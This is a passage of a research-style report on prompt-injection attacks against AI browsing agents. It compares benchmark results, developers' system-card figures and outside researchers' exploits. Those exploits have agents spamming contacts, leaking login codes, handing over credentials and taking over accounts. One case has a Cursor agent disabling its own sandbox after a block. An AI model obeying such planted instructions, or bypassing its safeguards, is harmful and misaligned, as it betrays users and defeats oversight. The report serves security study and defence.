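Some agents were more vulnerable here because they were better at finishing tasks. Once they clicked the login button, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to complete the form, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped partway or returned to the original task. But when the researchers tried each page up to nine times with Browser Use, every page succeeded against every model at least once. This made the per-scenario success rate 100%, although single attempts succeeded 86% of the time on average.

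Huang and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation more directly by comparing an adaptive attacker with one that picked valid attacks at random. They used copies of nine sites, including GitHub, Slack and Walmart, and ran eight models in the same agent program. Each attacker had 100 runs per site against each model. Both could place instructions in ordinary page text, a pop-up, a warning banner or an advertisement, and could also add text to the user's instruction.

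After each run, the adaptive attacker learned how far the agent had got. If the agent had seen the attacker's button but not clicked it, the attacker might reword the button or make it more noticeable. If the agent had clicked but not completed the attacker's goal, the attacker revised the instructions on the page that appeared after the click.

The average attack success rate rose from 15.2% with the random attacker to 20.4% with the adaptive one. About two-fifths of the increase came from GPT-4o, whose rate rose from 25.4% to 41.2%. For some models, the gain could be due to chance. Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 11.6% to 14.6%, but two repeats of the adaptive test gave 12.1% and 11.0%.

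The averages also combine attacks through the page with attacks through the user's instruction. The results for the newest models look different when the two are separated, as in these figures for the adaptive attacker.

| Model | Page text | Pop-up | Banner | Advertisement | Added to the user's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.9% | 42.3% | 39.3% | 29.3% | 56.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 29.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
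| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% |

Page attacks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, and incompetence is an unlikely reason. Clicking a button takes little skill, yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 clicked the attacker's in only 1.9% of page-attack runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 69%. Both newer models were also able to carry out the attacker's goals, since they did so in roughly a third of runs when the text was in the user's instruction. (For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paper gives this figure as 39.8% in one place and 32.9% in another.)

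When an attacker's text reaches the model as part of the user's instruction, as in CometJacking, complying with it isn't clearly a failure by the model.

However, the attacker in these tests was fairly weak. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, proposed the revisions, and it had to keep the core of each instruction and work within set templates. A skilled person or a stronger model might find page attacks that Qwen3.5-9B missed.

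### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The table gives the main result for attacks through page content, except that the overall figure for *ANGLER* includes attacks through the user's instruction.

| Test | Date | Models | Attacker | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WASP* (Evtimov and colleagues) | 2025 | Leading models of the time | Fixed injections, written by hand | Partial or full completion of the attacker's goal | Partial success in up to 86% of cases; full success often failed |
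| TRAP (Korgul and colleagues) | 2025, conference version 2026 | Six, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | Fixed templates | One click on a link or button | 13% to 43% |
| MUZZLE (Syros and colleagues) | 2026 | GPT-4o in the main test | Revises the attack after each failure | Full completion of the attacker's goal | 18 of 55 runs |
| Wang and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed templates in reviews, ratings and seller data | GPT-5 judges that the agent achieved the goal | 42% to 69% |
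| *LoginTrap* | August 2026 | GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Controls the page and refines the attack on stand-in models | Agent enters private data in a false login form | 86% on average |
| *ANGLER* (Huang and colleagues) | October 2026 | Eight, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Revises the attack after each run | Attacker's goal holds in the site's final state | 20% overall; 14% to 18% for each type of page attack |

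*LoginTrap* tested older models and let the attacker control the whole page, while *ANGLER* included two of the most resistant models in any of these tests. The difference between their results therefore doesn't show that false logins are four times as dangerous as the attacks in *ANGLER*, or that agents became safer between August and October.

The same model can also look much safer in one test than in another. GPT-5 clicked the attacker's link or button in 13% of runs in TRAP, but it did what the attacker wanted in 42% or 53% of runs in the tests by Wang and colleagues, depending on the agent program. The attacks were quite different. In TRAP, Korgul and colleagues tried to lure agents to an unrelated site, while many of the injections used by Wang and colleagues were shopping requests to a shopping agent.

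The choice of success measure can affect results just as much. In *ANGLER*, GPT-4o clicked the attacker's pop-up in 83% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in 42%. Under TRAP's rule, the same behaviour would have scored about twice as high.

All six tests cover page content, but none covers text that a site repeats from a link or search box. Wang et al. and Huang et al. came closest in the runs where they added text to the user's instruction, but those runs resemble only the case where software submits a link's text as the user's prompt.

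Only TRAP reports a separate figure for claims of authority. Wang and colleagues also label attacks that imitate an authority, but the label applies to 11 of their 13 page-content templates, which leaves only two for comparison. MUZZLE's fake verification page, the login requests in *LoginTrap* and many of *ANGLER*'s pop-ups all depend on a claim that the site requires an extra step. None of these tests reports how often agents would have complied without that claim.

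Attackers can also imply authority through formatting. Promptfoo describes tests of agent data injection, in which an attacker makes text look like trusted metadata, such as the name of a message's author. Agents that mistook this text for real metadata clicked the wrong elements, ran commands or merged an outsider's code.

Simulated sites are also hard to use with company agents, which are often restricted to approved websites and can't visit a researcher's mock page unless somebody relaxes the rule under test. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to avoid this problem by inserting attacks into real pages from approved sites on the way to the agent, without changing the sites themselves. The paper reports no test results. The tool's 820 attack texts come from six published collections, including *WASP*, so an agent that resisted them all might only have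 learned to recognise familiar attacks.

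## How resistant are the newest models?

The companies that build these models also test them, and they can switch a product's safeguards on and off, which outside researchers usually can't. They publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four large developers and found detailed browser results only from Anthropic. Much of the evidence on the newest browsing agents therefore comes from one company testing its own products.

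### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has changed its browser test at least twice since November 2025. The table separates the rate per attempt from the rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test and attacker | Model | No safeguards, per attempt | No safeguards, per scenario | Safeguards, per attempt | Safeguards, per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
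| November 2025: Best-of-N attacker, 100 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | Not given | 1.4% | Not given |
| February 2026: Best-of-N attacker, 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 16.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| May to July 2026: professional red-teamers, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
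| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |

The Best-of-N attacker in the first two tests tries and combines many techniques that Anthropic knows to be effective. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that this attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered. The browser extension's original safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each attack had worked, and Anthropic expected it to overcount successes. With 100 attempts per scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed could have been much higher than 1.4%.

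Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the February version of the test, in which a program, rather than a model, checked the outcome. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 did better than in the first test, with its rate falling from 8.0% to 5.1%, while Sonnet 4.5 did worse, with its rate rising from 13.8% to 16.2%. Sonnet 4.5's rate went from less than double Opus 4.5's to more than triple, although neither model had changed.

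For the third version, Anthropic used professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. It kept the 129 scenarios out of training and chose them so that the model would always see the attack. The scenarios and the attacker both changed between February, when Opus 4.6's rate was 0.5%, and May, when Opus 4.8's rate was 31.5%, so the increase does not by itself show that resistance fell.

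Comparisons within the third test are much safer. Opus 5 resisted far better than Opus 4.8, and the improvement doesn't follow general capability. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, gave way in 29.7% of attempts, while the less capable Sonnet 5 did so in 0.9%. Letting a model reason at length before it acts, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, doesn't consistently help either. In the browser test, it raised Opus 4.8's rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. In a coding test, it lowered the same model's rate from 17.4% to 7.0%. (The figures in the table for the third test are with extended thinking, and those for February are without it.)

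Safeguards account for most of the protection in some products. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (2026) gives results with "auto mode", which scans incoming content for injected instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous. With these safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5, although nearly a third had succeeded without them. Against Opus 4.8, one attack in 1,290 succeeded. When Anthropic first released that model, the attack success rate with safeguards was 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. The rate fell to 0.08% after Anthropic introduced newer safeguards for its browser products.

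The figures without safeguards don't describe Anthropic's own Claude Cowork, which scans for injections even when auto mode is off. Anthropic gives no browser result for that intermediate setting. However, VentureBeat points out that the full set of safeguards doesn't come with the model when developers use it through Anthropic's programming interface. A shop that built its own kettle-buying agent on Opus 5 should therefore plan around the 3.7% figure rather than zero, unless it added its own protections.

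The newest model in the series is Opus 5.5, from September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is slightly more cautious, claiming similar or better performance on every injection test. It also reports that, in tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Refusing a malicious user is a different skill from ignoring a malicious web page, and a new model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

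### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can usually try again after a failure. The kettle reviewer could post ten differently worded reviews, or try the same trick on ten shops. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has published results that can be used to check this formula. Its Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) consists of attacks that thousands of people refined in an online competition. It covers agents that use software tools, not browsers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

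| Attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100, probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt succeeds about 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures could fit these three figures equally well, but any good fit would have to include some scenarios that are much harder to attack than others.

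The 63% figure probably overstates the danger from web pages, because someone who plants text on a page can only use indirect injections. Anthropic published two sets of ART results for Opus 4.5, one for indirect injections only and one that also counted direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder's figures seem to be from the combined set, since Anthropic later reported a rate of 16.5% for indirect injections against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, using corrected grading.

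The same formula can be applied to the browser results, where Anthropic gives both the rate per attempt and the number of scenarios that failed.

| Model, without safeguards | Rate per attempt | Failed scenarios expected if attempts were independent | Failed scenarios, out of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 126 | 81 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 41 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 12 | 9 |

Each attack attempt was four times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but the two models failed in almost the same number of scenarios, 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. Over 40% of attempts succeeded in the scenarios where Opus 5 failed, while Sonnet 5's nine scenarios included 12 successful attempts in total. An attacker with one attempt would therefore do better against Opus 5, but an attacker with ten would do about equally well against either model.

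An even clearer example comes from a separate test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios, but every success came in the same one. Scanning for injections roughly halved the number of successes, but some attacks in that scenario still worked.

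An average rate therefore obscures how much the risk varies between scenarios. In most of them, an attacker can try repeatedly without success, but in a few the attacker succeeds quickly and can then use similar wording against other people whose agents run on the same model. If buying a kettle from review pages were one of Opus 5's weak scenarios, the 3.7% average would understate the shopper's risk. Anthropic doesn't identify the scenarios that failed, so customers can't check whether their own tasks resemble them.

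### What a score of zero can show

With auto mode on, the red-teamers failed in all 129 scenarios against Opus 5. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate in scenarios like these could still be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios is (1 − 0.023)^129, or about 5%.

Counting attempts instead of scenarios would make the bound look ten times tighter, at about 0.23%. But that calculation assumes the ten attempts in each scenario are independent, and the results without safeguards show that they aren't. Anthropic ran Opus 5 with and without extended thinking and got zero both times. Both runs used the same 129 scenarios, so the second adds little information about scenarios Anthropic didn't test.

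The bound also depends on the scenarios being a random sample of the situations an agent will face, but Anthropic curated them. The attacks reached the model through screenshots or page text. The result is therefore little evidence of how the model would handle, for example, a link that fills in the user's prompt, because that text never arrives as page content. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who makes a hundred attempts instead of ten.

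Anthropic describes the test as adaptive but doesn't say whether the red-teamers wrote new attacks for each model or could see how auto mode had responded to earlier attacks. If they mostly reused attacks that had worked on older models, the zero would show that auto mode stops those attacks, but it would be weaker evidence that auto mode stops attacks designed to get past it.

Anthropic has previously reported a zero success rate that did not hold up against a stronger attacker. In November 2025, it tested Opus 4.5 with extended thinking as the model operated a computer through its screen. The Shade attacker had up to 200 attempts at each goal and never succeeded, even without safeguards. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks, and by February 2026 it had worked with Gray Swan to produce a stronger version of Shade. Against the same model, this version achieved 78.6% of its goals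 at least once in 200 attempts without safeguards, and 64.3% with them.

The February test conditions favored the stronger attacker. Anthropic described the scenarios as simplified, with injections that the model would always encounter, and expected attacks to succeed less often in real use. It makes a similar point about all its tests against adaptive attackers, since a real attacker usually doesn't know which model and safeguards a target is using and risks detection with every attempt. This is a reasonable argument for expecting real rates below the measured ones, but it doesn't justify returning to the original rate of zero, which reflected the first attacker's weakness as much as the model's strength.

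A model may also behave more carefully because it suspects a test. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how Chrome engineers try to avoid this. Their agent visits what appear to be ordinary addresses, such as YouTube's, but software redirects it to one of thousands of simulated sites, because the engineers had found that an obviously artificial address could give the test away. In Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour and misuse, Sonnet 5 said in 6% of runs that it suspected it was being tested, a rate the company called concerningly high. Those tests didn't involve hostile web pages, so it is unknown how much such suspicion affects the browser figures.

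### A benchmark with several companies' models

Gray Swan's newer benchmark, for indirect prompt injection, can be used to compare developers. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic and other developers. In a competition with 28 scenarios, participants looked for attacks that would make an agent do irreversible harm by leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making a payment the user didn't intend. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

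Anthropic replaced ART with this benchmark because its models scored so close to perfect on ART that they were hard to tell apart. These are the results after 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
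| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. If attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, the success rate after 15 would have been about 38%. The measured rate was 20%, so its weaknesses also seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios.

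Anthropic's models rank differently on Gray Swan's benchmark than in the browser test. Sonnet 5 had the best browser result without safeguards but the worst benchmark result of these four Claude models. Mythos 5 did very badly in the browser test but well on the benchmark. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and software tools, with no separate category for browsing. A buyer who used this table to choose a model for a browsing agent could easily choose the wrong one.

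The comparison has possible biases in both directions. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards, while rival models ran as their developers offer them to the public, perhaps with safeguards, which would tend to make the rivals look better. But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and the benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, so a model that has learned to recognise attacks of this kind could score well and still fail against new ones. Models whose weaknesses participants probed directly in the competition are also at a disadvantage, so Anthropic advises against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was one of them, with the models in the table.

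A live contest avoids the problem of fixed attacks. For Sonnet 5's release, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers won prizes for successful injections in 11 new scenarios. The participants didn't know which models they were attacking. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 0.19% of attacks succeed, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it released the model, so the Opus 5 card has no contest results.

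Skilled people wrote the attacks in both tests, but Opus 4.8's attack success rate was 0.19% in the contest and 31.5% in the browser test. The contest didn't include browsing as a separate category, and its rate counts every valid attempt, including early guesses. For the browser test, Anthropic selected scenarios with high-quality attacks that the model was certain to see. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting either one as "the" attack success rate for Opus 4.8 would be misleading.

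### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have published

VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one place, a test of known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link an assistant to outside services. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking.

GPT-5.5's robustness score of 0.963 means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Opus 5's browser rate without safeguards is also 3.7%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, while professional red-teamers attacked Anthropic's model in a browser. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where both models faced the same attacks, GPT-5.5's attack success rate after 15 attempts was about ten times that of Opus 5.

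*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its newer model GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. By those scores, indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time, about 290 times as often as direct ones. This is a news site's account of OpenAI's own figures, which can't be compared with Anthropic's browser results without knowing the attacker and the number of attempts. Tests from outside the company, by Huang and colleagues, provide better evidence on OpenAI's recent models. In those tests, attacks through page content almost never worked on GPT-6.1 Sol, although the attacker was fairly weak.

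According to VentureBeat, Google said Gemini 3 had increased resistance to prompt injection but published no success rate for attacks. Google has been more open about the design of its defenses. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* lists several layers of protection and acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt, so fixed rules outside the model also restrict which addresses the agent can open.

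VentureBeat found results for LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards from Meta. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks. Attackers can study this benchmark, and the result doesn't show how well a Meta browsing product resists attack.

VentureBeat made this comparison in spring 2026, and the companies may have published more since, but its main conclusion is still useful for reading such disclosures. Anthropic published the highest attack success rates that spring, and VentureBeat treated this as a strength because rigorous, published tests give buyers evidence they can use. If buyers penalized the company with the worst published number, developers would have good reason to run weaker tests or publish nothing.

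### Has anyone solved the problem?

In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented the result of zero in 129 scenarios as a possible turning point. The article contrasts it with OpenAI's December 2025 view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its text is more careful than its headline, explaining that the zero depends on auto mode and that Opus 5 alone had a rate of 3.7%.

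There is a good case for optimism. On the same 129 scenarios, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.9% against its successor, Sonnet 5. With safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against three models. Most of the attacks that Khodayari and colleagues found on real pages were crudely worded and relied on a careless agent. Such attacks would probably fail against these products nearly every time. For a person comparing kettles, the remaining risk may be small next to ordinary hazards such as fake reviews that fool the shopper directly.

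OpenAI's statement is compatible with all of this because it is about whether the problem can be fully solved, not how far the attack success rate can fall. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection whatever a visitor types, so nobody has to estimate a success rate. Anthropic's zero, by contrast, measures how two layers of classification and a trained model performed against particular attacks. A new attack could get past all of them, and an attacker needs to find only one scenario where that happens.

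Anthropic hasn't claimed to have solved the problem either. In November 2025, when its lowest attack success rate was about 1%, it wrote that this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. The Opus 5 card makes stronger claims about how the model compares with others, but it presents the zero rate as a result for one product setting.

Outside testers still report successful attacks on the newest models. PromptArmor, a security company, claims in *FrontierBreach* that the attacks in its benchmark have worked on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it believes no other benchmark has achieved. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's browser result. Both companies have a commercial interest in what they report, since PromptArmor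 benefits when models look vulnerable and Anthropic benefits when Claude looks safe.

Whether a low attack success rate counts as a solution also depends on how much legitimate work the agent disrupts to achieve it. Anthropic staff who tried early versions of Sonnet 5 complained, among other things, that it was too quick to suspect prompt injection, and Sonnet 5 went on to get the best browser result without safeguards. In February, Anthropic accepted a slightly higher attack success rate from new safeguards because they raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic. The browser results for Opus 5 don't include how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked.

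## Do safety constraints hold in the products people use?

Developers' tests measure how often attacks succeed in scenarios they chose themselves. Outside researchers more often take a product that anyone can install, sign it in to some accounts and try to make it break a rule. For an agent comparing kettles, the most important rules are to do only what the shopper asked, to ask before buying anything or sending a message, never to disclose a password, and not to carry private data from one account to another.

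The broadest outside study comes from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its researchers presented it in August 2026 at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers found more than 20 security issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

### Staying within the user's task

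In one of Zenity's demonstrations, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X. The linked page contained hidden instructions for the agent. Atlas opened the user's WhatsApp account, which was already logged in, and sent every contact the same message asking them to sign up too, so the attack could have spread from one user to the next. The attack didn't need a flaw in WhatsApp, because Atlas sent the messages from the user's own account.

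The researchers call their technique "intent collision". The attacker mixes their own request with the user's, which makes the two hard to tell apart. This may explain why the attack worked even though messaging every contact has little to do with a newsletter. In the simulated shop built by Wang and colleagues, injected instructions worked much less often when they had little to do with the user's request.

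An attacker can also mislead the agent about what the user wants. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes attacks that planted false entries in the browser's history, which agents later read as facts about the user. In these attacks, Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers from a user's cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository. Tenable had earlier attacked Gemini in a similar way through a person's Google search history.

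In other attacks, Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge opened developer tools running on the user's own computer. The attacker gained control of the machine through Comet and Gemini, while Copilot corrupted a database. Google and Microsoft had tried to block their agents from reaching such tools, but Zenity bypassed both restrictions.

### Asking before buying or sending

OpenAI's safeguard for actions like the WhatsApp messages failed in the newsletter case. Nolan (2025) describes it as requiring the user to explicitly confirm sensitive actions, such as sending messages or making payments.

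The safeguard did better with a purchase at first. The researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in the basket of a signed-in Amazon account and enter the attacker's delivery address, but OpenAI's protections stopped it from completing the order. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so without the researchers having to trick it with an injected instruction.

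A constraint on one agent therefore doesn't bind another agent that it can send requests to. OpenAI's protections stopped Atlas at the checkout but didn't stop it from messaging Rufus, which only required typing text into a chat box. Rufus received the request from a customer's signed-in account. Possibly neither agent broke its developer's rules, even though the user never approved the purchase. To prevent this, OpenAI could extend its rule to any order that results from its agent's actions, even if another agent places it, or Amazon could confirm the order with the customer through something the agent can't operate, such as the customer's phone. None of these accounts includes a response from Amazon.

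Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has a mode in which Claude should ask before acting. Zenity reports that its main attack on the extension worked in that mode too. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the researchers hid harmful code behind a step that looked benign. Even if Claude had asked about that step, the user would have had little reason to refuse.

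In a case from October 2026, researchers at Forever Security examined the browsers embedded in five AI coding assistants and found that text on a web page could direct the agent in one of them, Cursor. The page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked permission to run the command, which the developer could approve with a single keypress. In this test, the command only opened the computer's calculator, but an attacker could have launched any program.

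Cursor also had a sandbox, a restricted environment that should stop a command from affecting the rest of the computer. The sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack doesn't always work and depends on which model the developer uses, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. An agent that treats a blocked action as an obstacle to finishing its job may help an attacker by removing a protection that a more passive program would have left alone.

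Products also differ in when they ask the user for approval. Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security*, a review of the market at the end of 2025, lists the default settings of several browsers. Opera's Neon paused for transactions and downloads, The Browser Company's Dia required manual review whenever the agent filled in a form or wrote a draft, and Brave's Leo asked when a second model flagged an action. A message to a shop's assistant is neither a transaction nor a download, so Neon's rule might have missed it. Dia's rule would more likely have caught it, but the user would also have had to approve a lot of harmless typing.

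### Keeping credentials secret

In June 2026, LayerX published a test of five agentic browsers (Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and one extension (Claude in Chrome). The user asked each agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, which was meant to persuade the agent that ordinary rules didn't apply. In the last step, the agent had to copy login details from the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and submit them. All six agents did so. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none of them flagged this as a violation of its rules.

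LayerX's explanation is that an agent that believes it is playing a game follows the game's rules and treats handing over a password as another move. That is plausible, but LayerX doesn't report testing the agents on a page that asked for the same credentials without the game. The agents might have copied them anyway, because the user had told them to win and the page presented copying as the way to do that. OpenAI had warned about such open-ended requests in December 2025, in a statement that Nolan quotes. It said that wide latitude makes an agent easier to influence, even with safeguards in place.

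The credentials in LayerX's test were in a harmless text file that the researchers had prepared, but Zenity's attack on Comet took over a user's account with the password manager 1Password and locked the user out. The attack began when the user asked Comet to accept a meeting invitation. The 1Password extension was unlocked, so the agent didn't need the master password. A rule against revealing passwords is of limited use if the agent can operate the software that stores them.

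Some products pass some tests of this kind. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a separate study in which attacks aimed at personal data worked on four of seven AI browsers.

### Keeping accounts apart

Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading what another website shows the user. For example, a script on a shop's page can't read the user's email in the next tab. But a browsing agent acts with the user's access, so it can read both pages. If it copies a sentence from the mailbox into the shop's review form, the policy doesn't stop it, because the browser handles the agent's actions as if the user were reading and typing.

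Brave, which makes a browser with its own AI assistant, published an early demonstration of an attack on Comet in August 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a user who asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained hidden instructions. Without further input from the user, Comet looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail, and posted both in a public reply. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

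A week after Brave's post, LayerX reported CometJacking, an attack that used a link to steal private emails. Trail of Bits found that several products, which it didn't name, leaked data from one site to another. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome was more extensive than Brave's. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and the user asked Claude to summarise the latest messages. The attack then copied the inbox to the attacker's server and shared every file in the user's Google Drive. It also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, which was possible because Claude could read the verification codes those services emailed. A second copy of Claude carried out the password resets.

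Connecting a mailbox to an agent is particularly dangerous because many websites treat access to someone's email as proof of identity. An agent that leaks one verification code from the mailbox lets an attacker into a different account.

### Responses, fixes and versions

The table gives each company's response. For LayerX's test, the responses are those that LayerX itself reports.

| Finding | Product | Reported to the company | Response |
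|---|---|---|---|
| Login code posted in a comment (Chaikin and Sahib) | Comet | 25 July 2025 | First fix incomplete; a second seemed to work, but Brave later found that the problem remained |
| Credentials in a puzzle (LayerX) | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| | Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| | Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| | Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |
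| Mail, files and accounts (Zenity) | Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Classed as "informative"; unpatched in August 2026 |
| Messages and purchase (Zenity) | Atlas | January 2026 | Acknowledged; OpenAI says it has strengthened protections |
| Local files and password manager (Zenity) | Comet | By March 2026 | Access to local files blocked; Zenity got past the block twice |
| Planted history and local tools (Zenity) | Several, including Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge | Before August 2026 | No separate response given |
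| Hidden command (Help Net Security) | Cursor | 10 September 2026 | Fixed on 1 October, without a reply to the researchers |

Comet's history suggests that a fix can block a reported attack without removing the underlying weakness. Zenity (2026) published the Comet findings in March, and Perplexity put a hard limit on the agent's access to local files. Zenity's researchers then found two more ways to reach the same files. The limit was still useful because it stopped the original attack regardless of which instructions the agent followed, but the agent followed a stranger's instructions to look for files as readily as before.

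Atlas is harder to judge because SecurityWeek described its flaws as unpatched in August 2026, while OpenAI said it had deployed updates earlier in the year. Both could be true if the updates made the attacks harder but left the agent able to act across accounts. SecurityWeek considers that ability the reason there is no easy patch.

The companies and the researchers also disagree about what needs fixing. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies issued fixes after hearing from Zenity, while others called the behaviour intended. Anthropic labelled the report "informative", a term bug-reporting programmes commonly use for reports that don't call for a fix. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, partly agrees with the companies. In *PleaseFix* (2026), he calls the features he exploited, such as Claude's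 ability to run scripts on any website, "design choices, not vulnerabilities". But he objects that the companies chose badly and rely mainly on the model's training to prevent misuse.

None of these reports names the model version tested, so the results are difficult to apply to current products, although the dates help a little. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* notes that Anthropic opened the extension's beta to all paying subscribers on 18 December, the month of Zenity's first report to the company. LayerX reported its Atlas finding nine days after OpenAI released the browser. Both products were therefore very new when tested, and the public learned of the tests more than half a year later.

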